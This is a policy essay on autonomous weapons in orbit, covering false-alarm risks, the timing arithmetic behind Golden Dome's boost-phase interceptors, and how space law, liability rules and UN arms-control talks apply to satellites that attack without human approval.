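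The chain could also start without a hostile act. Contact can fail because of a solar storm or a broken antenna, and jamming is difficult to attribute. Suppose automatic defenders encounter 200 harmless visits a year and misread one in 1,000. The chance of at least one mistaken response in a year is:

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18 per cent

This treats the errors as independent, which they would not be in a swarm of escorts running the same software.

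The political scientist Jeffrey Lewis warned in 2004 that small satellites and autonomous approaches would create more room for "misperceptions, mishaps, and mistakes", as The Space Review recalled a decade later. Commercial operators have since added to the confusion. A CSIS threat assessment republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) warned that other countries could easily mistake commercial servicing and debris removal for an attack, which might cause unintended escalation in a crisis.

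### Deterrence and surprise

American commanders believe that weapons in orbit make an attack less likely. General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, thinks deterrence depends on a "credible, acknowledged" means of damaging or destroying enemy satellites (TWZ, 2026). He wants destructive weapons as well as jammers (Breaking Defense, 2026). Bingen (2026) argues in *Space Superiority and the Military Tools to Secure It* that such weapons can strengthen deterrence if the armed forces build them into their wider operations.

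These are arguments for having weapons, all of which people could control. The argument for automation is that an enemy planning a surprise attack on satellites would have good reason to jam their links first, so that nobody on the ground could respond. A satellite that can defend itself without a link removes much of the benefit of jamming. This is the lost-link argument in the weaker form that applies to Ukrainian and Russian drones that choose their own targets. Schiess has said that forces need to know an adversary's intentions in real time "so that we can be there before them", according to Defense Daily. Software could act sooner than people, but it would be acting on a guess about intent at the stage when inspecting and attacking satellites look the same.

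Deterrence also requires the other side to know roughly what will provoke a response. Meink argued that acknowledging the weapons could deter enemies but that revealing details could undermine that deterrence. This is reasonable for a weapon under human control, since a government can still issue a warning during a crisis. An automatic defender with a secret trigger distance cannot deter anyone from crossing that distance, and an approaching satellite may cross it by accident. To deter, the distance would have to be public, which would let an enemy wait just outside it.

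Samson fears that the announcement will backfire, because China and Russia can use it to justify their own weapons and the United States depends on space more than any other country. Other experts expected both countries to act more openly as a result, Novelly (2026) reported in *US military has ‘on-orbit’ space weapons, Air Force Secretary reveals*. Schiess instead cited Russian and Chinese advances as the reason for the disclosure, Novelly (2026) reported in *‘It was time’ to admit US has weapons in orbit*. It will be hard to tell who is right, because nobody is known to have destroyed another country's satellite in the decades before the announcement, so a few more years without such an attack would not prove that the weapons deter.

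The case for automation is much stronger when the response is harmless. A satellite that moves away or closes a shutter over its camera loses little if the approaching satellite was only inspecting it. But an enemy can exploit automatic dodging to drain the satellite's fuel. If each dodge changes its speed by 1 metre per second, and it carries enough fuel for a total change of 100 metres per second, a hundred approaches will empty the tank. The approaching satellite can also keep following it.

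There is little reason to leave people out of the decision to attack a satellite that approaches slowly. They may have only 100 seconds after the first clear sign of danger, but they have more than an hour beforehand to warn the approaching satellite's owner, move their own satellite and decide what to do if the other one does not brake. An automatic attack is easier to justify when the whole engagement lasts a few minutes and the target is unmistakably hostile. This is the argument for the missile interceptors that the United States wants to put in orbit.

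## Golden Dome's space-based interceptors

Golden Dome is the missile defence system that President Trump ordered in January 2025. His order called for weapons in orbit that can destroy a long-range missile during its boost phase, the few minutes when its engines are burning. Each weapon would be a satellite carrying a small rocket, tipped with a homing device that destroys the missile by ramming it. The engagement would be so short that people might have no time to approve it.

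### The programme in late 2026

The Space Force has agreements worth up to $3.2 billion with 12 companies. Jamison (2026), in *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*, names Anduril, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon among them. The companies are competing for prizes at four milestones. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), all 12 have passed the first milestone, a set of ground tests of parts such as engines and data links. For the second, starting in 2027, they have to launch an interceptor to a chosen point in space. Each team that succeeds gets $126 million, and the first to do so gets another $40 million.

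Trevithick (2026) noted in *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor* that no American test of an interceptor in orbit was publicly known by 4 December 2026. China seems to have tried first. In October, its satellite Shiyan-33 fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, according to three anonymous sources in a Reuters report published by The Straits Times, *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026). Reuters could not establish whether the projectile hit.

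The Pentagon wants Golden Dome to have an initial capability by the summer of 2028 and to be complete in 2035, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). The 2028 stage will mostly connect existing defences, and the goal for the interceptors that year is a demonstration. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, told lawmakers that "we will not go into production" if the interceptors prove unaffordable, Defense One (2026) reported.

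Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years, but the Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system matching Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Interceptors in orbit account for $743 billion of this, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. That would pay for 7,800 satellites, which together could engage only ten missiles at once.

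The system needs so many satellites because they keep moving. They have to orbit at 300 to 500 kilometres to reach a missile in time, and at any moment nearly all of them are too far away to intercept it. Firing two shots at each of ten missiles requires only 20 of the 7,800 satellites to be in range. Thin air also drags the satellites down within about five years, so the United States would have to build some 30,000 over two decades.

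Guetlein complained that CBO had not consulted his office, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Pushes Back on CBO's Trillion-Dollar Golden Dome Estimate*. But a CBO director said the Pentagon had refused CBO's requests for briefings, the Arms Control Association reported. The Pentagon's design may well be smaller than the one CBO priced. In November, senators who oversee defence spending asked for another independent estimate.

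### An engagement, second by second

Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, summarise the timeline that the American Physical Society worked out in 2003. For a solid-fuel missile that burns for 180 seconds, it looks like this:

| Step | Seconds after launch | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0 to 30 | The missile climbs to about 7 kilometres, where clouds no longer hide it from infrared sensors in orbit |
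| Tracking | 30 to 45 | Computers work out where it is heading and choose an interceptor |
| Launch decision | 45 | The timeline allows no time for this |
| Flight | 45 to 180 at most | The interceptor flies to where the missile will be |
| Impact | Before 180 | The interceptor rams the missile |

Liquid-fuel missiles climb more slowly than solid-fuel ones, so detection takes about 45 seconds and tracking another 20. According to Lair and colleagues, the National Research Council's *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) used the same times. One physicist argued in 2003 that newer satellites could cut the delay before an interceptor's launch to 30 seconds, and sensors have improved since then. Lair and colleagues also consider a 15-second delay, which would require a breakthrough in sensing and leave "functionally no decision time".

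The interceptor usually has less time than the 180-second limit allows. When the engines stop, the bright exhaust disappears and the missile can begin to release its warheads and decoys. Even a hit just before then may let a warhead fly on and land short of its target, perhaps in an allied country. To prevent this, the interceptor usually has to hit several seconds to several tens of seconds earlier.

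### The price of thirty seconds

Suppose the interceptor flies at 6 kilometres a second and a person takes 30 seconds to approve the launch. The delay shortens the interceptor's reach:

reach with no decision time = (180 − 45) × 6 = 810 km

reach with a 30-second decision = (180 − 45 − 30) × 6 = 630 km

Each satellite covers a roughly circular area, which shrinks with the square of its reach. To cover the same ground, the constellation has to grow by a factor of:

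(810 ÷ 630)² ≈ 1.65

That is 65 per cent more satellites. A faster interceptor would not change the percentage, because its speed cancels out.

The calculation assumes that the interceptor reaches full speed at once, that it starts at the missile's height, and that satellites are spread evenly over the area they defend. Real interceptors need time to accelerate. If one accelerated steadily and took 40 seconds to reach full speed, it would lose 120 kilometres of reach in both cases, and the growth would be 83 per cent. Descending from orbit also increases the effect of any delay, because it leaves less range for travelling sideways. The even spread is an approximation, since satellites spend more time near the northern and southern limits of their orbits.

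The missile's burn time matters more than any of these corrections. Lair and colleagues calculated how many interceptors would keep one in range of every missile in three imagined attacks. At 6 kilometres a second, an extra half-minute has very different effects:

| Attack | Time available after launch | Interceptors if launched after 15 seconds | Interceptors if launched after 45 seconds | Growth |
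|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 fast-burning North Korean missiles | 100 seconds | 1,703 | 4,065 | 139 per cent |
| 110 Chinese missiles in silos | 190 seconds | 10,455 | 15,082 | 44 per cent |
| 34 Russian Sarmat missiles | 345 seconds | 1,103 | 1,328 | 20 per cent |

North Korea may not be able to build such a missile yet; Lair and colleagues chose it to show how much burn time matters. The Russian case looks cheap because it allows interceptions up to 100 seconds after the engines stop, when the missiles may already have released most of their warheads. In the Chinese case, the delay adds $42 billion to the initial cost, even at $1.3 million per interceptor, a price Lair and colleagues consider unrealistically low.

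Their modelling also suggests that CBO assumed a delay of only about 15 seconds, though CBO does not state one. If so, its 7,800 satellites already depend on a nearly automatic launch. CBO puts the boost phase at three to five minutes, so a further 30 seconds of delay would require roughly 25 to 49 per cent more satellites. At CBO's average of $22 million each, the first set of satellites alone would cost another $43 billion to $85 billion.

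### The argument from speed

These figures support an argument that speed compels autonomy:

1. An interceptor has to hit the missile while its engines are burning.
2. Detection and tracking use up much of that time.
3. Every second that people spend deciding shortens the interceptor's reach.
4. The country cannot afford enough extra satellites to make up for the lost reach.
5. The system must therefore fire without waiting for human approval.

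The fourth premise is the weakest because it concerns money and depends on how long the enemy's missiles burn. North Korea's Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds, according to American officials. With 65 seconds for detection and tracking, allowing 30 seconds for a decision would require about a third more satellites. That would be expensive, but a country willing to spend $743 billion on interceptors could choose to pay for it. Against a missile that burns for 100 seconds, the same decision time would require nearly five times as many satellites, which hardly any country would pay for.

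The automatic system also fails against missiles that burn out even faster. An early American study reportedly found that engineers could cut a solid-fuel missile's burn to 60 seconds by giving up less than 20 per cent of its payload. An interceptor launched 45 seconds into that burn could fly only 90 kilometres in the remaining 15 seconds, which is not far enough to get from its orbit down to the missile. The argument from speed is therefore strongest for missiles that burn too fast for human approval but slowly enough for the interceptors to reach them.

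An officer with 30 seconds to approve an intercept would see a track rising from a silo field and a computer's classification of it as hostile, but would have no time to telephone anyone or look at other evidence. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, by the British board's account, and accepted what the screen showed. Waiting for this approval could require a much larger constellation without adding much human judgement. People could still exercise control before the launch or after the interceptor has left its satellite.

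### Deciding earlier or later

One option is to keep the interceptors locked in peacetime and let the president unlock them for a particular region during a crisis. This uses none of the time available for the engagement and greatly reduces the opportunities for error. If 200 rockets a year lift off from the region and the interceptors are unlocked for ten days, only five or six of those rockets are at risk of being intercepted by mistake.

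Advance authority doesn't help against a surprise attack, however, which is one of the threats Golden Dome is meant to stop. In September Guetlein gave priority to defence against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", according to the Arms Control Association. A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on the country's leaders, who might be killed before they could unlock the interceptors. In the system that CBO priced, each layer could keep operating if it lost contact with national command, but for the interceptors in orbit this would be useful only if someone had already delegated the authority to fire. Unlocking them is also risky, since an enemy who noticed might take it as preparation for an American first strike.

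With a human veto, the system would fire by itself, and a supervisor could then order the interceptor to turn aside. An interceptor starting 810 kilometres away flies for 135 seconds, during which the sensors keep collecting data and the missile's course becomes clearer. The supervisor therefore has better evidence than was available at launch, and the interceptor loses no reach. A false alarm would use up one interceptor, which CBO estimates costs about $22 million, and leave a small gap in the constellation.

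An interceptor only 200 kilometres from its target reaches it in 33 seconds, which leaves a human operator little time to veto the attack. The veto also depends on a radio link that an enemy would try to jam. Jamming would defeat the defence if the interceptor turns aside whenever it loses contact, or remove the veto if the interceptor carries on. Under the Pentagon's definition, a weapon is still autonomous if its operator can only veto its attacks.

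The United States could also wait to intercept a missile until its engines have stopped. An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, mostly unpowered through space, so waiting gives people many minutes to become surer that an attack is under way and to decide what to do. But Williams and Dahlgren (2022) point out that targets in later phases can deploy countermeasures and manoeuvre. In a vacuum, a light balloon shaped like a warhead follows the same path as a real warhead, which makes it harder to know which objects to hit.

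The best arrangement is probably to lock the interceptors in peacetime, unlock them by region in a crisis, and let supervisors call off individual shots. This gives up boost-phase defence against a surprise attack. CBO's design also includes ground-based interceptors that engage missiles later in flight, and humans could still approve their use against such an attack.

### Rockets that look like missiles

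A system that fires in under a minute has to recognise an attack from the first part of a rocket's climb. Some space rockets are converted missiles, including Russia's Dnepr, which Lair and colleagues note used the first two stages of the SS-18 missile and flew from the same silos. For its first few minutes, a Dnepr satellite launch would have looked much like a single-missile nuclear attack. Lair and colleagues warn that a delay of only 15 seconds could lead to attacks on peaceful space launches and on sounding rockets, which carry research instruments up and fall back.

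People have mistaken harmless launches for attacks even with far more time to decide. In 1995 Russian early-warning crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and the alert reached President Yeltsin before they saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia. The system could require several launches at once before it fired, but then it would let a single missile through. It could ignore announced launches, but an enemy could announce one as cover for an attack. As with Patriot, real attacks are so rare that most alarms would probably be false.

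An enemy might also provoke false alarms on purpose. Lair and colleagues imagine China regularly launching sounding rockets whose boosters imitate the exhaust of a DF-31 missile. If the system fired two interceptors at each rocket, every response would cost $44 million at CBO's price, and the constellation would gradually run out of interceptors. This trick would work better against a faster and more automatic system.

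### What tests can show

The tests so far have focused on software. The first large-scale tests checked command and control and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). The programme's deputy director said in November that the command system had "passed with flying colors", but the Pentagon has released few details. Reaching a chosen point in space in 2027 will be much easier than hitting an accelerating missile whose exact path nobody knows in advance.

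A realistic trial against even the ten-missile attack in CBO's estimate would be very hard to stage. The United States would have to launch ten long-range missiles almost together and fire 20 interceptors, worth $440 million, at them. It could not launch the missiles from North Korea, and other nuclear powers might mistake the volley for an attack. By the 3/*n* rule, 30 such trials without a failure would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent. The interceptors alone would cost $13 billion, more than twice the $5.6 billion that Congress gave the interceptor programme in 2025. A single trial against 110 missiles would use nearly $5 billion worth of interceptors.

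Engineers will therefore test single interceptions and calculate the rest. Suppose each interceptor hits nine times in ten. Two shots would then stop 99 per cent of missiles, and the chance of stopping all ten would be:

0.99^10 ≈ 90 per cent

This holds only if the misses are independent, but an exhaust plume or decoy that fooled one interceptor would probably fool all 20. Tests against American target missiles cannot rule out such a shared failure. No one can rehearse the wider battle either, in which an enemy might blind the sensors with lasers or explode a nuclear weapon in orbit.

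False alarms are easier to test for. The United States could run the detection software with the interceptors locked and record what it would have fired at during every real rocket launch in the world. A few hundred rockets go into orbit each year, so one year without an error would suggest that the false-alarm rate is about 1 per cent or less per launch. At 1 per cent, the system would still attack several harmless rockets a year if the interceptors were always unlocked.

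### When the target has no crew

Automatic fire is easier to justify for space-based interceptors than for most other weapons, because ballistic missiles carry no people. A mistaken interception would normally destroy only a rocket and perhaps a satellite, whereas the Patriot shootdowns killed aircrew. If a false alarm would at worst destroy a $100 million rocket, and holding fire may mean losing a city, firing makes sense even when only one alarm in a thousand is real.

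This reasoning fails if the rocket has a crew. Chinese astronauts lift off from Jiuquan, as Shiyan-33 did, and their capsule's escape system is designed for a failing rocket, not a collision at several kilometres a second. A locked list of crewed launches would reduce this danger if someone kept it up to date. Debris from an intercepted rocket could also hit people on the ground.

The most dangerous mistake would be to shoot down a nuclear power's test missile. Russia and China regularly test long-range missiles, and during a crisis either might fire one as a warning. If American interceptors destroyed it, the country that launched it could conclude that the United States was preparing to strike first and was disabling its ability to retaliate. The American government would have minutes to explain that software had made a mistake. Its explanation would be more convincing if engineers could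 show which rule caused the error, but the Pentagon has disclosed too little to tell whether the software that classifies launches follows written rules or has learned from data.

The interceptors may also be used against satellites. American officials regard the weapon that China tested as a threat to satellites too, according to The Straits Times, and one source called it a "system of many targets". China and Russia could see the thousands of American interceptors passing over them every day in the same way. Lair and colleagues expect the two countries to respond with lasers, anti-satellite missiles and perhaps explosive or nuclear weapons stationed in orbit. Each of these weapons would add ways for an automatic defence to misidentify a threat, and would also give its operators more reason to leave it switched on.

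## Law and arms control for autonomous weapons in orbit

Suppose country B, without giving notice, sends an uncrewed satellite to photograph a communications satellite belonging to country A. B's satellite drifts in at 10 metres a second. When it is 10 kilometres away, A's uncrewed escort satellite classifies it as an attacker, turns towards it and rams it. Nobody in A approved the ramming. The escort's classifier is a neural network, and A's engineers cannot say why it classified B's satellite as an attacker.

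Existing law makes A answerable for much of this, but it did not forbid A to put the escort in orbit.

### What the Outer Space Treaty bans

The United States, Russia and China all belong to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the basic agreement on what states may do in space. Article IV forbids states from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. It also bans military bases and weapons tests on the Moon and other celestial bodies. But *U.S. Weapons in Orbit* (West, 2026) points out that there is no general ban on conventional weapons in orbit around the Earth. The weapons that the United States acknowledged in September therefore do not by themselves break the treaty, and neither do A's escort or Golden Dome's interceptors. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 did ban missile defences in orbit, but only for the United States and the Soviet Union, and the United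 States withdrew from it in 2002.

The treaty also refers to the use of space for "peaceful purposes". A few lawyers take "peaceful" to mean non-military, which would rule out the escort. Mercado writes in the Harvard National Security Journal that scholars and spacefaring states generally take it to mean "non-aggressive or non-hostile", which allows self-defence.

Bratu and Azcárate Ortega found no binding rule that explicitly addresses the use of AI in space. Ricci Bitti (2025), in *From the Legal Vacuum to Autonomous ASAT (Anti-Satellite Weapons)*, argues that the lack of binding rules has encouraged states to develop such weapons. But "vacuum" is too strong a word for the law on using them, because a rule against damaging other countries' satellites applies whether a person or a program gives the command.

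### Responsibility, due regard and consultation

Under Article VI, states bear international responsibility for their national activities in space, including those of private companies. If A's armed forces operate the escort, its acts count as A's own. A cannot escape responsibility by showing that no officer chose to ram the inspector, or that nobody understands the network.

Article VI also applies to private escorts, like the swarm that Shield Space has proposed. It requires the state to authorise a company's activities and keep them under "continuing supervision", which governments usually do with licences and reports, such as those SpaceX files with the FCC. That may be enough for a satellite that only dodges debris. But an operator with one ground station can reach a satellite in low orbit only about 3 per cent of the time, so an armed satellite would be unsupervised for most of the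 day. The treaty does not settle whether supervising the company is enough in that case.

Article IX requires states to act with "due regard" for the interests of others. A state must also consult other states beforehand if it has reason to believe that its planned activity could harmfully interfere with their activities. States have hardly ever used this consultation clause. B arguably should have consulted A before sending the inspector, but B could reply that taking photographs doesn't interfere with anything.

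A's duty is harder to apply, because an escort that decides by itself within seconds leaves no time for consultation. For the clause to have any effect on such weapons, A has to consult when it plans to switch on the automatic mode. A state that arms a satellite and lets it choose its targets has reason to expect interference, even if it cannot say with whom. A might claim that it had no such reason because it could not predict what the network would do, but accepting that claim would reward A for not investigating its own weapon.

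### Whose fault is the collision?

B will probably want compensation. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, if a space object causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, the state that launched it must pay even if nobody was careless. If the object damages another country's satellite, the launching state pays only if the damage is due to "its fault or the fault of persons for whom it is responsible".

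The convention does not define fault, and no tribunal has had to define it. A dead Russian satellite and a working American one collided in 2009 and were both destroyed, but neither government brought a claim under the convention. Ricci Bitti asks who is accountable when an algorithm makes a mistaken decision in orbit, and finds little systematic work on the question.

Only states and persons can be at fault under this wording, so B has to look for a human mistake rather than blame the network. The engineers may have trained the network on attackers but not on harmless inspectors. The officials who approved the escort may have accepted too few tests, or the commander may have switched the escort on in an orbit where inspections are common. B does not have to prove which of them was careless, because A is responsible for them all. The network's opacity is therefore less of an obstacle here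 than in a criminal trial, where prosecutors have to prove what one defendant knew.

It is harder if everyone followed a reasonable procedure. Suppose A tested the escort in 3,000 simulated encounters with harmless visitors, and it rammed none of them. By the 3/*n* rule, this supports an error rate below one in 1,000. If the true rate is just under that and the escort meets 200 harmless visitors a year, the chance that it rams at least one of them in five years is:

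1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63 per cent

A can argue that 3,000 clean tests show proper care. B can reply that A should have done this calculation and seen that its tests did not rule out that a collision was probable. B has the better argument, because even though A could not have foreseen this particular mistake, it could foresee that some mistake might well occur, and it chose to risk other countries' property.

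B still has to prove its case, and A holds the test results and the escort's logs. Either country can demand a claims commission, but the commission's decision is binding only if both have agreed to be bound by it. The convention defines damage as injury or loss of property, so if the escort had jammed the inspector for a week and left it intact, B could probably recover nothing.

States could solve the problem of proof by applying the rule for damage on the ground to any harm a satellite does without human approval. Nobody would then have to explain the network. B would have to show that the escort hit the inspector, which tracking data would establish, and that no person approved the collision. The rule could presume the second point if the owner kept its logs secret. Armed forces would probably resist such a rule, and compensation would come years too late to calm the crisis a collision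 caused.

### Could A call it self-defence?

Article III of the Outer Space Treaty applies international law, including the UN Charter, to activities in space. The Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authority. Force used in self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. An essay in Just Security argues that lawyers have paid too little attention to these limits, and that the limits have "huge potential" to address fears about anti-satellite weapons.

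A's escort would very probably fail the test of necessity. At ten kilometres an inspector and an attacker can still look the same, so A had no evidence of an attack. A also had about fifteen minutes left to move its satellite or telephone B.

If the escort had followed a written rule to ram anything within ten kilometres, A's lawyers could have read the rule and rejected it before launch. With a network, they would have had to estimate from tests how often the escort would ram a harmless visitor, and the law sets no maximum acceptable rate.

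A government that attacks by mistake usually argues that it honestly and reasonably believed it was under attack. Lawyers disagree about how far such a belief excuses the attack. The argument hardly works for A, because no official believed anything about the inspector until after the collision. A could only argue that it had been reasonable to rely on the escort's assessment, which would depend on the test record.

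### Whether the law of war applies in orbit

Pobjie's encyclopedia entry *Outer Space, Military Uses of* describes space as a legal domain in which international law applies. Western governments and the ICRC take this to include the law of war, so an attack in orbit would have to satisfy the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution. Russia and China have resisted saying so in UN documents, arguing that it could make war in space seem acceptable. The ICRC replies that the same rules have never made war on land lawful.

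Lawyers who agree that the law of war applies in space may still not know when it starts to apply. In *Humanity on the Final Frontier*, Kuplic and Sawmiller (2024), then lawyers at US Space Command writing in a personal capacity, list the lack of clear standards on this point among the main difficulties. A and B were at peace before the collision. If one damaged satellite is enough to start an armed conflict, the escort's attack had to comply with the law of war; otherwise, only the rules on self-defence and the space treaties applied.

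The main treaty, Additional Protocol I, applies its rules on protecting civilians to "land, air or sea warfare" that may affect civilians on land. A lawyer could argue that a fight between two satellites is none of these. This probably matters less than it seems, because the basic rules also exist as customary law, which has no such wording. Article 36 of the protocol, which requires states to review new weapons, is not limited to any place and would cover an escort.

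The text on autonomous weapons that experts adopted in Geneva in September 2026 would probably not cover an autonomous spacecraft that rams an uncrewed satellite, because the text concerns only weapons that kill, and such a collision kills nobody. The convention behind the Geneva talks also regulates weapons in armed conflict, and a conflict may not have begun when the spacecraft attacks. A treaty based on the September text might therefore cover a drone that hunts tanks but exempt most weapons in orbit, unless they threatened a crewed space station.

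Treating machines without crews differently makes some sense. *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), a report for the International Institute of Space Law, includes a case for "humane" autonomous space weapons. But ships and aircraft depend on satellites for navigation, so disabling the wrong satellite could kill people far from the fight. If two nuclear powers misread such an attack, many more could die.

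### The UN talks on an arms race in space

The UN has discussed an arms race in space since the early 1980s. The current forum is an open-ended working group, which all member states may join. According to the UN text that nuclear-news reposted as *United Nations Open-ended working group on the prevention of an arms race* (2026), the group has a mandate from 2025 to 2028 to make recommendations and meets for two five-day sessions a year. It replaced two rival groups. Western states had backed one to discuss responsible behaviour, and Russia had backed the other to work towards a treaty.

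Merging the groups did not end the dispute. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, described progress in the UN's space security forums in 2025 as stalled. An article republished by the Secure World Foundation said the July 2025 session had made cautious progress, but criticised its "silences on key threats" and limits on civil society participation. Later that year, VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna, proposed concrete measures for the July 2026 session in *Unlocking Progress on PAROS* (2025). Canada and Pakistan presented working papers at a side event during that session, according to VCDNP's *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* (2026).

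The group achieved "arguably very little" in its second year, which ended in December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026), a summary of a Breaking Defense report. Jessica West, the researcher who explained the gap in Article IV, said the rival powers seemed to be living in two different worlds. On 5 December, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, had accused China of trying to conceal its first use of a weapon from space. The US Air Force secretary confirmed the United States had tested weapons in space too, according to Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026).

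Autonomy has had only a small part in space law and arms control. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega wrote in 2025 that multilateral debates had not yet explored AI and space security in any detail.

### The Russian and Chinese draft treaty

Russia and China presented a draft treaty in 2008 and revised it in 2014. Its parties would promise not to place weapons in space and not to use or threaten force against each other's space objects. The 2014 version defines a weapon as an object "produced or converted" to destroy, damage or disrupt other objects. It preserves the right of self-defence and leaves verification to a possible later protocol.

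The United States objected in both years that nobody could verify such a ban. It also complained that the draft did not stop states from building or stockpiling ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, which Russia and China have tested. According to Ricci Bitti, many NATO members consider existing law sufficient and prefer voluntary confidence-building measures, such as notices and information exchanges.

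The objection about verification is strong because the draft's definition depends on purpose. A could say that it built its escort to refuel satellites, and nobody could disprove this by looking at the escort. Defining weapons by capability, as the Geneva text does, would not help much, because nearly any satellite that can steer can ram another. The ban would then also cover satellites used for inspection, refuelling and debris removal.

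However, the objection that the treaty omits ground-based missiles is a reason to widen it, not to reject a ban on weapons in orbit. The American position is also harder to defend now that the United States has acknowledged having weapons in orbit but refuses to describe them.

Voluntary rules have a mixed record. The European Union proposed a code of conduct for space in 2008, but the proposal collapsed in 2015 after the United States withdrew its support, as Ricci Bitti recounts. IISL proposes adding guidelines on AI to an international code of this kind, but states would first have to revive it.

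States have made more progress with a narrower pledge. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, five months after a Russian test left more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. More than 35 countries have since made the same pledge. In December 2022 the General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to do so. Russia and China voted against, and India, which destroyed one of its own satellites in 2019, abstained.

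A's escort would not break this pledge, which covers tests of missiles launched from Earth. The escort was already in orbit, and the collision was not a test. It might not even leave much debris. Engineers usually expect a satellite to shatter if the impact delivers at least 40 joules for each gram of its mass. If the escort weighs as much as the inspector and hits it at 20 metres a second, the impact delivers:

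½ × 20² = 200 joules per kilogram, or 0.2 joules per gram

That is about 1/200 of what is needed, though the impact could still break a solar panel or burst a fuel tank. A pledge designed to prevent debris therefore does little to prevent slow attacks.

### What outsiders can check

Telescopes and radars can detect surprisingly small changes in a satellite's motion, because the effects accumulate. If a satellite in low orbit speeds up by only 0.1 metres a second along its path, its distance from its predicted position after one day is roughly:

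3 × 0.1 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 26 kilometres

Many governments, companies and even hobbyists can measure a difference of that size. They can learn much less about what is inside the satellite.

| Question about a satellite | Can outsiders answer it? |
|---|---|
| Where is it? | Yes, in most cases |
| Has it manoeuvred? | Usually, within hours or days |
| Has it broken up or released something? | Yes, if the pieces are larger than about ten centimetres in low orbit |
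| What equipment does it carry on the outside? | Partly, from close-up pictures |
| What is it for? | Only by inference from its behaviour |
| What would make it attack? | No |
| Does a person have to approve an attack? | No |

Inspectors could check a satellite for explosives or a projectile before launch. But they could not rely on what they learned about its software, because the owner can transmit a new version once the satellite is in orbit, where nobody can visit to inspect it. On the ground, a team could at least seize a drone and read its memory.

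Outsiders can sometimes infer from a satellite's behaviour that it is automated. If an escort satellite always turns towards an approaching satellite within five seconds, even when it is out of contact with the ground, a person is probably not approving each move. But outsiders may not know about every relay satellite its owner uses, so they may wrongly think it is out of contact. The escort may also behave differently when it is about to ram something, and it may do that only once, leaving observers no earlier example to study.

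In the 1980s Canada studied a satellite called PAXSAT that would verify a treaty by examining other satellites up close. Its pictures could reveal a weapon that ground telescopes would miss. But an automatic escort might ram such a satellite, because it would look exactly like B's inspector. States would have to agree on rules for approaching satellites before they could use this method to verify other agreements.

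### A ban on weapons in orbit

Under the Russian and Chinese draft, A would have broken the treaty when it launched the escort if it had built the escort to ram other satellites. B could not have known this until the collision. Even then, A could claim that the escort was a servicing satellite that had malfunctioned. A's opaque software would make this claim harder to refute, because nobody could show from the weights that A had intended an attack. If A admitted that the ramming was deliberate, it could invoke the draft's self-defence clause.

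A ban would still have some value against an open programme like Golden Dome's. It would make the programme unlawful for the countries that joined, and nobody could disguise thousands of interceptors as refuelling craft. It would be least effective against a few armed satellites that look like ordinary ones, and most of the satellites that now approach others fit that description.

### Limits on approach and notice

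States could instead agree on how closely and how fast one satellite may approach another, and how much notice its owner must give. The distance follows from the time people need:

minimum distance = permitted speed × time needed to decide

If visiting spacecraft may approach at no more than 5 metres a second and a government needs two hours to respond, the distance limit has to be 36 kilometres. An operator that can contact its satellite only every 12 hours would need a limit of 216 kilometres.

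The limit could not apply to every passing satellite. If 10,000 satellites were spread evenly through a layer of low orbit 100 kilometres thick and crossed one another's paths at about 10 kilometres a second, about 600 would pass within 36 kilometres of any given satellite every day. The limit would therefore have to cover only satellites that approach another slowly in a nearly matching orbit, which seldom happens by accident. It would not cover an attacker that crosses at high speed or a jammer operating from further away.

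B's inspector would have broken this rule twice, by approaching at 10 metres a second and by giving no notice. Other countries could confirm the first breach from their own tracking data. They could also see that the escort turned and closed in, so A could not plausibly claim that the inspector had hit the escort. But B's breach would not entitle A to ram the inspector. Under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, no state can claim sovereignty over any part of space, so the 36 kilometres would not be A's territory, and entering them would not in itself be an armed attack.

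If B had given notice, A could have told the escort to expect a visitor. An enemy might announce an inspection as cover for an attack, but A would then know when and where to watch. The main obstacle is probably that the countries with the most capable inspector satellites value surprise. America's GSSAP satellites and Russia's Luch satellites would be much less useful if they had to keep their distance. NASA and SpaceX announce manoeuvres to each other, which shows that notice is practical, but neither is trying to spy on the other.

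### A duty of human authorisation

States could also agree that a person must approve any act meant to disable another country's satellite. A would clearly have broken such a rule, because nobody approved the ramming. The engineers would not have to explain how the network arrived at the escort's classification to establish the breach.

The rule would need a precise definition of approval. Otherwise, A might claim that an officer had approved the attack a month earlier by ordering the escort to ram any attacker. To prevent this, the rule could require approval to ram a particular satellite during a particular approach.

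Outsiders could not use tracking data to check whether A had complied, and A could forge a log of the approval after the collision. The duty would therefore serve mainly as an instruction to A's own forces. It would still have some value, because a government that fears accidental war has its own reasons to follow it.

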